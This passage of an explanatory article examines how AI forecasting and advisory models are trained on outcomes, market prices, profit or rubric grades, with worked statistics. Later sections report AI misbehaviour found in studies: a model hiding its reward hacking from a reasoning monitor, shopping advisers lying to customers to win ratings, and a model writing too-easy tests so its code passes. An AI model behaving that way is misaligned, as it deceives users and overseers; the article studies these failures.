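Training raised the score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The gain is equivalent to raising the probability given to the actual outcome from about 65% to 69% on every question. A forecaster who always said 18.8%, the share of similar questions that had resolved yes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, training added only about 3 points.

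### Learning to search

In the runs described so far, someone else had collected the evidence before the model saw the question. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the model search the web itself and trained it on questions about events that had not yet happened. Each evening the system asked up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would fall within a certain range. The following evening it looked up the results, calculated the Brier scores and updated the model.

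Over eight days of training, the forecasts of three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The system discarded 35.65% of the questions because it could not find answers in time, even though they were about the next day. A developer who discards unanswered questions about slower events risks training only on events that resolve quickly.

Ye and colleagues had their model, AlphaBet, research and forecast each Polymarket event on several dates before it was decided. Each forecast received a Brier score, so 1,028 events provided 3,965 forecasting tasks. Training lowered the model's Brier score on 230 later events from 0.731 to 0.626, on a scale where 2 is the worst score and giving every option the same probability scores 0.771. When the model trained on only one date per event, its score was 0.668. The additional dates supplied no new outcomes, but they improved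 the forecasts, most of all when the outcome was more than two weeks away.

The researchers also applied OpenForecaster's training method to the same starting model. The resulting model scored 0.765 on these events, worse than before training, though it improved on a second set of questions. They think it did worse on these events because OpenForecaster's method trains on fixed evidence. The model searched and read less, using 8.3 tool calls per forecast instead of 12.4.

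| Run | Model size (parameters) | Training data | Reward | Time until the outcome | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket | 14 billion | 10,000 market questions and 100,000 generated ones | Brier score | Varies with the market | 1,265 questions |
| Turtel and colleagues, *Future-as-Label* | 32 billion | 5,120 generated questions | Log score | Days to several weeks | 500 generated questions and 293 from Metaculus |
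| Chandak and colleagues | 8 billion | About 52,000 generated questions and 2,000 from Metaculus | Correct answer plus Brier score | At least a month after the latest news supplied | 302 questions |
| Thinking Machines (Mantic) | 120 billion | About 10,000 generated questions | Brier score | Set by each question's deadline | One Metaculus tournament |
| Han and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Up to 500 questions a day for 8 days | Brier score | One day | 500 questions from one day |
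| Ye and colleagues | 106 billion | 1,028 events on 3,965 dates | Brier score and format | From under 3 days to over 14 | 230 events, plus 343 from another benchmark |

### Outcomes or market prices as labels

Developers can reduce the effect of luck on training by using market-price labels, which means scoring each forecast against a prediction market's probability instead of the outcome. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* that market prices are better labels when the training data contain few similar events, and that outcomes are better when there are many.

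Market prices can be a better guide to the true probability than outcomes are until enough events have resolved. For example, if events of a certain kind have a 65% chance of happening, a single outcome, coded as 0% or 100%, has a standard deviation of about 48 percentage points around that probability. For the average of n outcomes, the standard deviation is 48/√n points. If the market is typically wrong about these events by 5 points in the same direction, the error in the average falls below the market's error only after about 91 events.

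The argument depends on the market making the same error repeatedly. If its errors on different events were independent, they would average out too, and faster than the luck in the outcomes, so outcomes would never become a better training signal than prices. The number 91 also falls quickly as the market's errors grow, to about 10 for errors of 15 points.

Levy trained small models on prices from the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions. The reward was the average log score a forecast would get if the market's probability were correct. After training, models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had average scores between −0.42 and −0.31, compared with −0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training. This score measures how well a model reproduces market prices, so the result does not show that the small models would have predicted the outcomes better than Claude.

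Levy also trained models on the outcomes of past questions from Metaculus and Manifold, a play-money prediction market. These models ended up answering 50% to every question, which Levy attributed to noise. But the label wasn't the only difference between the two experiments, since the models trained on outcomes had to search old versions of Wikipedia articles, while the others received a summary of the news. The experiments also kept the division by the standard deviation. The other runs show that training on outcomes can work with a few thousand questions.

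The drawback of price labels is that a model trained only on prices learns the market's mistakes along with its knowledge. It may smooth out random errors in individual prices, but if the market consistently overestimates the chance that bills will pass, the model will too. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model would struggle to beat the market, and suggest combining prices with outcomes. If a fraction w of the label comes from the price, the average label is

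w × market price + (1 − w) × true probability

If the market price has a weight w of 0.3, the price is 50% and the true probability is 60%, the average label is 57%. The model can therefore learn most of what the market missed, while the random noise in the label shrinks by 30%. Xu and colleagues describe the choice between the two kinds of label as a trade-off between variance and bias.

*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) used such a mixture to train a model to predict whether announced mergers would succeed. The market's weight in the training target is 0.3 when a deal is announced and falls to zero as the deal nears its conclusion. The market probability comes from a week after the forecast, so the target also contains some later information. Suppose the market gives a deal a 90% chance of success a week after the announcement, but the deal eventually fails.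 The target for failure is then 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 100% = 73%, instead of 100%.

Prices are therefore most useful for rare events that have a market, such as elections. Most company strategy decisions are also rare, but investors seldom trade on them, and prices are noisier in markets with few participants. Mergers are an exception because share prices reflect what investors expect.

### Training on profit

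Developers can also use the profit an adviser makes as its training reward. Profit matters directly to an investor, but *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it depends on the size and timing of bets and the willingness to take risks, as well as on accuracy.

*When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where a forecaster who is less accurate than the market makes money. An event has a 60% chance, the market price implies 50% and the forecaster predicts 90%. The market is closer to the truth, but the forecaster buys shares at 50 cents that are worth 60 cents on average. If the forecaster always buys one share, a forecast of 51% earns the same profit as one of 90% or 100%, so a model cannot learn from that profit which probability is correct.

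Letting the bet grow with the disagreement makes matters worse. Suppose a forecaster who says p buys 2(p − m) shares at the market price m, or bets against the event if the number is negative. The profit is then

2(p − m)(y − m) = [(m − y)² − (p − y)²] + (p − m)²

The part in square brackets is the amount by which the forecaster's Brier score beats the market's. The last term is never negative and adds to the forecaster's profit for disagreeing with the market, whatever the outcome. In the example, the correct forecast of 60% earns an average of 2 cents, while 90% earns an average of 8 cents and 100% an average of 10 cents. A model trained on this profit would learn to forecast 100% whenever it estimated that the event was even slightly more likely than the price implied.

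A forecaster who is more accurate than the market will make money on average with these bets, because both parts of the same equation are then positive. Gu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for any proper score, provided that the market is liquid enough for the bets not to move the price much. Other strategies don't guarantee a profit. For example, with three possible outcomes, a forecaster can be more accurate than the market overall and still lose money by betting only on the outcome where they disagree most.

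Profit becomes a proper score if the reward is the logarithm of the investor's wealth and the investor divides all of that wealth among the outcomes in proportion to the forecaster's stated probabilities. This strategy comes from the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets. If the outcome that happens had a stated probability of p and a price of m, the investor's wealth is multiplied by p/m. The reward is ln p − ln m, which is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. The market's score does not depend on the forecast, so the forecaster maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probabilities.

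*Avalon-M1* (2026) trains a model in simulated trading with a modified version of this reward. The unmodified logarithm gives a bankrupt investor a reward of minus infinity, which would outweigh every other result in training. The method therefore prevents any advantage from falling below about −3.9, the lowest value that standard GRPO can produce with 16 samples. This makes training manageable, but a developer who needs to rule out bankruptcy can no longer rely on the infinite penalty.

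Other trading rewards depend more on the designer's choices. *Trading-R1* (2025) scores recommendations to buy or sell a share by the share's return relative to the market's, which removes luck that affects all shares at once. It penalizes a wrong direction more heavily than it rewards a right one. If the penalty were 1.5 times the reward for a move of the same size, and the price would rise or fall by the same amount, the model would need to be more than 60% sure of the direction before recommending a trade.

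Li (2026), in *Towards Smarter Trading*, bases the reward for a trade on the difference between the account's value five trading days later and what it would have been without the trade. A function then flattens large gains and losses, so a rare disaster reduces the reward by less than in proportion to the money lost. The model also receives a reward for keeping purchases between 5% and 15% of the account. It therefore learns to limit the size of its bets partly from the designer's rule, not only from market results.

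### Leaks from the future

Most runs use past events, so information from after the forecast date can reach the model and inflate its score. One source of leaks is the model's original training text. *Future-as-Label* tested Qwen3 on forecasts from February 2025 onwards, but Chandak and colleagues point out that Qwen3 has no official cut-off date, so it may already have seen some of the outcomes. They tested it only on events after its release in April 2025. Qwen3 had the same knowledge before it was trained to forecast, so leaks from the original text alone cannot explain the improvement in *Future-as-Label*, though the forecasting training may have taught the model to use that knowledge more.

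News searches can also leak answers, because publishers update old articles and search engines rank results using later information. Chandak and colleagues used a fixed archive and gave the model only articles published at least a month before the answer. Leaks in their generated questions were a worse problem. More than 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, and training without removing such clues made the model a worse forecaster. *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, attributes this to shortcuts the model learned from the questions.

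The choice of questions can leak the answers even when the text does not. Suppose a researcher collects resolved questions in June, and some ask whether an event will happen before the end of the year. Those questions have resolved early only because the event happened, so a model can score well on these by always answering yes. Turtel and colleagues avoided this problem in their test by using only questions whose scheduled closing date had passed, but they did not filter the training questions this way.

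Mantic's test has a different weakness, because the training questions cover August 2024 to December 2025 and the test questions come from the second quarter of 2025. The model did not train on the test questions, but a training question from the autumn could reveal who had won an election in May. Turtel and colleagues prevented this by dating every test forecast after the last training outcome.

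In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an environment that lets a model search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, limited to those published up to a chosen date. AlphaBet was trained there on events from after its starting model's release and tested on events from the following months, so its results are less likely than most to reflect leaked answers. FutureWorld avoids leaks entirely because its questions are about the next day's events. However, its models could look up betting odds, so some of their improvement may come from learning to find and copy the market's forecast.

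### Questions that share a cause

The 1,265 questions in Turtel and colleagues' test provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would, because Polymarket often lists several temperature ranges for the same city and day, and one reading settles them all. If the questions came in groups of five, and the differences between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of 0.25 within each group, the test would provide only as much evidence as 1,265 / (1 + 4 × 0.25), or about 630, independent questions. The seven combined forecasts beat o1 by 0.011, which was significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level when each question counted as independent. With half as many effective questions, it would not be significant at either level. The improvement over the untrained model is more than twice as large and more robust. Ye and colleagues partly accounted for this kind of correlation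 by treating all forecasts about one event as a single unit when they calculated their margins of error.

Shared causes matter even more for profits. In the 2024 presidential contests, a trader who trusted Polymarket's prices and bet against those on Kalshi, a rival exchange, would have earned 73 cents per dollar nationally and 49 cents in the battleground states, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). The states tend to swing together, so these gains are not independent successes. The same strategy lost money in the races for governor.

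### Simulated bets

Turtel and colleagues simulated buying one share on every test question, choosing whichever side was priced below their model's forecast. The best model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. The market's Brier score gives an estimate of how much luck could affect that profit, because it averages the squared difference between price and outcome, which is also the squared gain or loss on a share before fees. With 1,265 questions and a Brier score of 0.151, the standard deviation of the total would be √(1,265 × 0.151), or about $14, if the questions were independent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the profit, even if the questions are correlated enough to count as only half as many independent ones.

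It is harder to tell how much of the profit came from training, because the untrained model also made money and o1 made $39. If o1 and the trained model bet on opposite sides of a quarter of the questions, luck alone would typically produce a difference of about $14, compared with the actual difference of $13. Most of the trained model's profit came from questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%. Its bets did no better than chance on questions where traders were confident.

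The simulation assumed that the model could always buy at the last quoted price plus one cent. In a real market, there may be nobody willing to sell at that price. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave AI models real money. One group lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket over the same month, so a reward based on profit would have been very different for the same models depending on the exchange.

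More recent models have not repeated the simulated success. In *ForecastGym* (2026), four models from 2026 lost between 3.7 and 5.7 cents per dollar when they held their bets until the outcome, but the margins of error are wide. Claude Sonnet 5's result, from 278 trades, is compatible with anything from a loss of 24 cents per dollar to a gain of 19.

Luck in betting can easily mislead a developer who looks for profitable runs. *JockeyBench* (2026) had 29 AI systems bet on horse races, five times each. Every system lost money on average, but 13 of the 145 runs made a profit.

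### Comparison with human forecasters

In the autumn of 2025, Mantic's forecasting system beat most of the professional forecasters and the Metaculus community's combined forecast in the Metaculus Cup, a major tournament. The system used general-purpose models that had not been specially trained on outcomes. Mantic's trained model was only slightly better than such models on its own, but combining it with other models was useful because it made different mistakes. The best mixture of five forecasts used two from the trained model and one from each of three other models.

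AlphaBet's results on events from March to May 2026 are less favourable to AI. For each event, Ye and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model and the market gave to the actual outcome. AlphaBet's probability was typically about two thirds of the market's, up from about half before training. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the researchers had not trained to forecast, did slightly better than AlphaBet but still worse than the market. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because they could search only a fixed news archive while traders could use any source.

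### What the models learned

Ye and colleagues also tested whether AlphaBet had become better at finding evidence or at turning evidence into probabilities. They saved the articles the model found before and after training, and gave both collections to several models that could not search. Those models' Brier scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training than with the earlier ones. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better.

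Most of the measured gain therefore came from how the model used evidence. But the trained model was also better by 0.035 when it had only the question and no articles. This part of the gain may come from learning how often various kinds of events happen and how confident to be without evidence. These skills are valuable for a forecaster, but they differ from noticing that a source is unreliable or that a company's plan has a flaw.

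One of Levy's examples of this failure involves a market on whether the ceasefire between Israel and Iran would be broken by July 11, 2025. The model received a summary that wrongly reported the market as having resolved to yes, and it gave a probability of 100%, although the market price was below 1%. Levy found that trained models of every size consistently followed such errors in the summaries they received.

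Rewarding outcomes can discourage this habit only if misleading evidence appears often enough in training. Some developers grade the reasoning instead, as in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026).

The runs also provide little evidence about long-term strategy. Chandak and colleagues asked OpenForecaster about events up to 2028, but they could check only whether its answers were consistent with one another. After training, its forecasts violated the rules of probability 44% less on one measure and 19% less on another. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody will know how accurate these were until the events are decided.

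## Experiments that reward the reasoning

A developer who rewards an adviser's reasoning does not have to wait for results, and a lucky result does not raise the reward. But somebody has to judge the reasoning, and people judge it differently once they know how things turned out. The usual remedy is outcome-blind grading, in which the judge does not know the result.

### Why graders should not know the result

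In Baron and Hershey's bypass case, a reader might suspect that the physician knew something the description left out. Their third experiment ruled this out by using gambles on a fair roulette wheel. Forty people rated decisions on a scale from −30 to 30. When a man chose an 80% chance of $300 over a certain $200, they rated his decision 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The result of the rejected option also affected ratings. When he took the $200, his decision averaged 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

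Telling people to ignore the result does not solve the problem. After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but they had still given higher ratings after successes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had rated successes higher, by 0.29 to 1.43 points on the scale from −3 to 3. Aiyer and colleagues found the same among 44 participants who said outcomes should not count. These participants rated the decision 1.71 on average after a success and 0.96 after a failure, a gap of 0.64 standard deviations. Most of the other participants thought outcomes should count.

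For the full sample, the gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. If the ratings were normally distributed, a gap of 1.10 means there is about a 78% chance that someone who learned the patient lived would rate the decision higher than someone who learned he died. The gaps in the original experiment were only 0.53 and 0.21, perhaps because each student rated both endings and many remembered their earlier answer. Graders of real decisions usually see only one ending, so the larger figures are probably the better guide. However, the replication used a single medical case, and neither experiment had a group that rated the decision without learning the result.

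### A rubric for forecasts

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* describes DeepForecaster, a 35-billion-parameter model that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained with outcome-blind grades. The model searches the web in stages. At the end of each stage, it writes its current probabilities, the evidence, a summary of its searches and a to-do list in a notebook. The program then deletes everything else from that stage, and the model continues with only the question and the notebook. Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each stage on a five-part rubric.

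| Part | What earns points |
|---|---|
| Search | Looking for facts that could change the forecast, and stopping when new results only repeat old ones |
| Evidence | Relying on current, identifiable sources, and not counting copies of one report as independent |
| Inference | Separating facts from assumptions, and considering the main competing scenario |
| Probability | Giving probabilities that fit the evidence, and changing them in proportion to new evidence |
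| Notebook | Recording evidence, conflicts and uncertainty without distortion |

Each part has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points, so a stage can earn up to 30 points. The reward is

reward = points / 30, or −1 if the stage contains a fatal error

Fatal errors include inventing a fact, distorting the notebook, forecasting the wrong event or date, using a leaked result and stating impossible probabilities. A stage that scores 24 points earns 0.8, but a stage that scores 30 points and contains one invented figure earns −1.

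This penalty is large enough that the judge does not have to catch every invention. Suppose an invented source would raise a stage's reward from 0.6 to 0.9 if the judge missed it. If the judge catches a share d of inventions, the expected reward for inventing is 0.9(1 − d) − d, which is below 0.6 once d exceeds about 16%.

In one run, the model forecast whether the food company Campbell's would report adjusted earnings above 39 cents a share the next day. It found analysts' estimates of 39 and 40 cents, which had fallen over three months, and company guidance that implied about 42 cents. It put the probability at 34%. A judge can check whether these figures appear in the search results and whether the model weighed the evidence on both sides, without knowing what Campbell's reported.

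Judging whether the probability should have been 34% or 45% is much harder. The rubric forbids the judge to make its own forecast, and the probability part is worth only 6 of the 30 points. A stage with indefensible but not impossible probabilities would therefore still score 0.8 if it got full marks elsewhere.

The model first learned to use the notebook by imitating 4,730 stages from example runs. GLM-5.2 had checked these runs for invented facts and similar errors, but the researchers did not consider whether the final forecasts were correct. The model then trained on the rubric reward with 680 unresolved questions, so neither the model nor the judge could look up the answers.

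### Results on new questions

The researchers tested the models on 126 Polymarket questions that resolved between August 31 and September 5, 2026, and on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test. They trained versions with two algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They also applied the same rubric to the original model without the notebook, giving each run a single grade. The table shows the Brier scores.

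| Version | Polymarket | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.221 | 0.198 |
| Original model, rubric reward with PPO | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| Original model, rubric reward with GRPO | 0.162 | 0.179 |
| Notebook and imitation, before the rubric reward | 0.162 | 0.192 |
| DeepForecaster, rubric reward with PPO | 0.147 | 0.151 |
| DeepForecaster, rubric reward with GRPO | 0.160 | 0.176 |
| Market prices | 0.134 | |

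On the Polymarket questions, the best version improved from 0.162 to 0.147 with the rubric reward. Whether 126 questions can support a difference of 0.015 depends on how far apart the two versions' forecasts were. If they typically differed by 15 percentage points, and irreducible chance accounted for about 0.134 of the Brier score, as the market's score suggests, the standard error of the difference would be

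2 × 0.15 × √0.134 / √126 ≈ 0.010

The improvement would then be only 1.5 standard errors, and luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Reaching two standard errors would take around 214 independent questions.

The improvement on ForecastBench, from 0.192 to 0.151, is more convincing because it is more than five standard errors under the same assumptions. Many of the questions share causes, since they ask about things like temperatures over the same few days. But even if the 229 questions provided only as much evidence as 60 independent ones, the improvement would be nearly three standard errors.

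The results also varied widely with the algorithm. With the same rubric, GRPO hardly changed the notebook model's Polymarket score, and PPO made the original model worse. The −1 penalty may weaken GRPO's signal. Suppose four answers earn 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and −1. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are about +0.7, +0.6, +0.4 and −1.7, so training mostly teaches the model to avoid the fatal error. Without the fourth answer, the other three would have advantages of about +1.2, 0 and −1.2, which separate good reasoning from mediocre reasoning much more clearly.

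The best version's gain on Polymarket came from better probabilities, not from predicting more outcomes correctly. It was on the right side of 50% for 97 questions, compared with 98 before the rubric reward. All 26 of its forecasts with at least 90% confidence were correct, which is encouraging, but a forecaster with a 95% chance of being right on each would also get all 26 right about a quarter of the time.

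The experiments did not include a copy of the model trained on outcomes with the same notebook and questions. They therefore support the claim that rewarding reasoning can improve forecasts, but not that it works better than rewarding results. The researchers also did not report how often GLM-5.2's grades agreed with those of human experts, or whether stages with higher grades led to more accurate forecasts. The latter would be easy to check, because the training questions have deadlines and their answers become available soon after training.

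Some of the improvement may come from market prices. The rubric gives points for anchoring a probability in a base rate, a market or consensus figure, or a breakdown into scenarios, so a model can earn them by finding the betting odds. In one run, the GRPO version forecast whether a character in a television episode would say "leprechaun". It began at 4% because the word is uncommon, then found that a main character was half leprechaun and that Polymarket had a high price for yes. It raised its forecast to 95% and was right. Finding the fact about the character was good research, but an adviser on company strategy will rarely have a market price to confirm what it finds.

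### Flawed reasoning and correct forecasts

Before training DeepForecaster, the researchers checked 150 runs by leading AI models on 30 Polymarket questions for reasoning errors, which they verified by hand. The models predicted the correct outcome about as often in runs with errors as in runs without them. The researchers concluded that outcomes cannot reveal flawed reasoning.

The sample is too small for such a strong conclusion. Suppose half of the runs contained errors and 70% of all the forecasts were correct. Even if all 150 runs were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two groups would be about 7.5 percentage points, so the check could easily miss a true difference of 10 points. The runs also covered only 30 different outcomes, an average of five runs per outcome. And counting correct predictions can miss a decline in the quality of the forecast probabilities,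 as it did in the gene experiment.

The finding also raises a problem for rubric rewards. If flawed reasoning is right as often as sound reasoning, removing the flaws should not make forecasts more accurate. Yet DeepForecaster improved, which suggests either that the check missed a real difference or that the model improved for other reasons, such as learning to find market prices.

### Less noise, if the rubric is right

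The paper also gives a theoretical argument for grading each stage. Suppose an adviser starts a stage with a forecast of 50% and finds evidence that correctly raises it to 80%. With the negative Brier score as the final reward, the expected reward rises from −0.25 to −0.16. The ideal credit for this stage is the difference, +0.09:

ideal credit = expected final reward after the stage − expected final reward before it

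An outcome-based reward replaces the first term with the actual final reward. If the event happens, the adviser receives −0.04, so the credit is +0.21. If it does not, the adviser receives −0.64, so the credit is −0.39. The average is 0.8 × 0.21 − 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.09, the same as the ideal credit, but the credit for any one stage varies by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.24. The researchers prove in general that a grade equal to the ideal credit leaves the average update unchanged and removes the noise from later events. AIVAT uses a similar idea to adjust poker results.

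The proof assumes a calibrated rubric, meaning one whose grades equal the ideal credit. DeepForecaster's rubric does not measure ideal credit. A careful search that finds nothing new can earn nearly full marks although its ideal credit is close to zero, while a careless search that happens to find the decisive document earns few points. It still makes sense to reward the careful search, since careful habits should help over many questions, but the theorem does not prove that they will.

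The researchers show that an imperfect rubric can still give a more accurate signal than outcomes if its error is small enough. But as with market-price labels, more data does not remove a consistent error. In the example, if a rubric on the same scale always gave 0.05 too much credit for a certain kind of stage, the average of outcome-based credits would become more accurate than the rubric after about 23 comparable cases:

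(0.24 / 0.05)² ≈ 23

With only five comparable cases, the rubric would still be the better guide. Rubrics are therefore most attractive in domains with few comparable cases, such as company strategy, but a rubric's bias is also hardest to measure there.

One rubric may not suit every subject. According to *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, UniPat AI's forecasting system, Echo, selects rubrics for each domain, while FinanceHarness uses rubrics that experts designed for financial research. A developer could also learn a rubric from data by keeping the criteria that best predicted accuracy on resolved questions. Luck would then affect the choice of criteria instead of every update to the model. It affects the choice among many advisers in the same way.

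### Reasoning that only looks rigorous

The main objection to rewarding reasoning is that the model may learn to write what impresses the judge. Xu and colleagues note that a coherent written argument is not necessarily the real basis for a model's conclusion. They consider a mismatch especially hard to detect in forecasting, because nobody knows the outcome yet.

DeepForecaster's judge had instructions not to reward length, self-praise, the rubric's own vocabulary or the number of searches. It can also compare the notebook with the search results, which makes some kinds of pretence harder. Even so, training with the rubric made the model's reasoning 16% longer with PPO and 26% longer with GRPO. Longer reasoning may be more thorough, and the PPO version did forecast better. But on ForecastBench, as the GRPO version did more research between its first and last notebook entries, its average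 confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

Google has reported a clearer case of training that changed a model's written reasoning more than its behavior. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discusses the company's approach to training that model. In a small, separate training run, Google had accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly, to a model's written reasoning. According to the company's safety report, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

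If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

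A rubric for forecasts could have a similar effect. If the judge deducts points for unsupported probabilities, the model may learn to base its probabilities on evidence, or it may learn to add supporting arguments to a number it would have given anyway, and both would earn the same grade. Rewarding only the final probability, as one of the football experiments did, avoids this pressure but gives up the chance to improve the reasoning directly.

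Google's penalty fell on the model's admissions, so the model could avoid it by leaving them out. DeepForecaster's judge instead gives points for things the model has to produce, such as sources and counterarguments, and the judge can check many of them. The risk is greatest for the parts the judge cannot check, including whether the stated arguments determined the probability.

### Showing evaluators the consequences

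An evaluator who relies on the adviser's own account is easy to mislead. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, demonstrated this with AI shopping advisers. In each conversation, the adviser knew the prices and features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. A customer who bought nothing received a value of 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature received −1. Otherwise the value was

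lowest price of a suitable product / price paid

so someone who paid $1,250 when a suitable product cost $1,000 received 0.8.

The researchers trained the advisers to earn good ratings from customers simulated by a larger language model. When customers rated the conversation immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the actual value of their purchases fell until it was negative. For example, one adviser claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none of them did.

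In the alternative method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), the evaluator sees a simulated consequence of the advice before rating it. For example, the customer buys the television, learns whether it has 8K resolution and then rates the advice. Under RLHS, satisfaction and actual value both rose during training, and actual value became positive. The adviser in the 8K example now told the customer that none of the televisions met the requirement. The method also improved restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. People in an online study made better choices with advisers trained this way and were more satisfied with them.

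Training on shopping alone also affected the models' results on tests of truthfulness, invented facts and flattery. The adviser trained with simulated consequences improved, and the one trained on immediate ratings got worse. This makes it more plausible that rewarding honest advice on questions that can be checked quickly could help with questions that take longer to check, although none of the tests involved long-term decisions.

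RLHS deliberately shows evaluators what happened, but this doesn't undermine the case for outcome-blind grading, because chance played little part in these purchases. The consequence revealed a fact that the adviser had concealed, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. In the bypass case, a single simulated patient who died would make the physician's decision look bad, just as a real death did. A developer could instead show the evaluator 100 simulated patients, of whom about 92 survived the operation and 8 died. The evaluator would then see the consequences without judging the decision by one chance outcome.

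The method also needs a simulator, and Liang and colleagues used a language model. They argue that even an inaccurate simulator can remove the incentive to mislead, as long as its predictions do not depend on what the adviser told the customer, because the adviser then gains nothing by creating false expectations. But the adviser can still learn to give bad advice from the simulator's mistakes. For example, a simulator that underestimates how often mergers fail would reward advisers for honestly recommending too many.

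### Approval instead of results

Training on results can also lead an adviser to set up its own success in ways the developer did not intend. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, addresses multi-step plans of this kind. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code, and its reward was highest when the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, success in the second step also rewarded the first, so the model learned to write tests that were too easy.

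MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means that training does not pass rewards from later steps back to earlier ones. Instead, an overseer rewards each step according to how useful the overseer expects it to be later. An easy test earns a poor grade even if it would help the code pass. In the experiments, this prevented the multi-step hacks that ordinary training produced.

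An overseer could grade a strategic adviser's proposal to enter a new market before anyone knew whether it would succeed, so the grade would arrive without delay and would not depend on luck in the result. But the adviser would learn only the kinds of plan whose value the overseer can recognize in advance. If the overseer wrongly thinks that small trial launches waste money, the adviser will learn to avoid them, however well they work.

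DeepForecaster's training has a similar structure, because each stage's grade trains only the text from that stage. The failures of immediate ratings in the shopping experiments show why the overseer also needs its own information. An overseer who knows only what the adviser has said about a market will approve steps based on those claims, so the adviser may still gain by exaggerating.

### Combining both rewards

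A developer can combine the two kinds of reward, as Turtel and colleagues did to some extent with their penalties for missing explanations. A simple combination is

reward = rubric grade − w × Brier score

where w is the weight of the outcome.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a model produces sound reasoning that leads to a forecast of 70% and flawed reasoning that leads to 90%. As calculated earlier, the Brier score favours the sound forecast by 0.04 on average, but this difference varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.183 per question. The table shows how many independent questions it takes for the sound reasoning's average lead to reach two standard errors, both when the rubric grades the sound reasoning 0.05 higher and when it grades the flawed reasoning 0.05 higher.

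| Reward | Rubric prefers sound reasoning | Rubric prefers flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric alone | 1 | Never |
| Rubric and Brier score, w = 1 | 17 | Never |
| Rubric and Brier score, w = 2 | 32 | About 600 |
| Brier score alone | 84 | 84 |

If the rubric is right, adding it to the outcome greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the rubric is wrong, the outcome can correct it only when the outcome's weight is large enough, and even then the correction takes much longer than it would without the rubric. With w = 1, the flawed reasoning keeps an average advantage of 0.01, so training on more questions only reinforces it. The calculation assumes that the judge gives the same grade every time, but real grades vary and would add some noise.

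A fixed penalty for invented facts is less risky than a general grade for quality, because a judge can check a source more reliably than it can assess an argument. A developer could therefore train the adviser's probabilities on outcomes and use a penalty to discourage fabrication. Most of the luck would remain in the reward, so this approach suits domains with many resolved questions better than company strategy.

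Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) tested combined rewards directly on people in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*. They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for the accuracy of their forecasts, the quality of their reasoning, both or, as a control, neither. Earlier research had suggested that holding people responsible for results tends to harm their judgement.

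In the tournament, accountable forecasters did better than the control group. Those held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. One possible reason is that the accuracy group could discover methods that worked for them, while the others had an incentive to follow an approved method even where it did not help.

Accountability for reasoning led forecasters to share their knowledge more effectively, which made people who read their explanations more accurate. Forecasters who were accountable for both accuracy and reasoning were more accurate than those accountable only for reasoning, and they shared knowledge better than those accountable only for accuracy. This matters for an AI adviser because a probability without a useful explanation gives a minister or a company board little basis for deciding whether to follow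 its advice.

The tournament's results came within months, and forecasters could learn from many of them, so its finding in favour of outcomes applies best to domains with regular feedback. Someone judged on a single forecast about the next twenty years would get no such feedback during the tournament, and without it the gap in accuracy would not have grown as it did over ten months.

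## Track records in forecasting, markets and medicine

Outside the laboratory, people often pick advisers by their results, with money and sometimes lives at stake. The records of economists, investors, trading programs and a treatment policy for intensive care show how well this works.

### Economists who called the extremes

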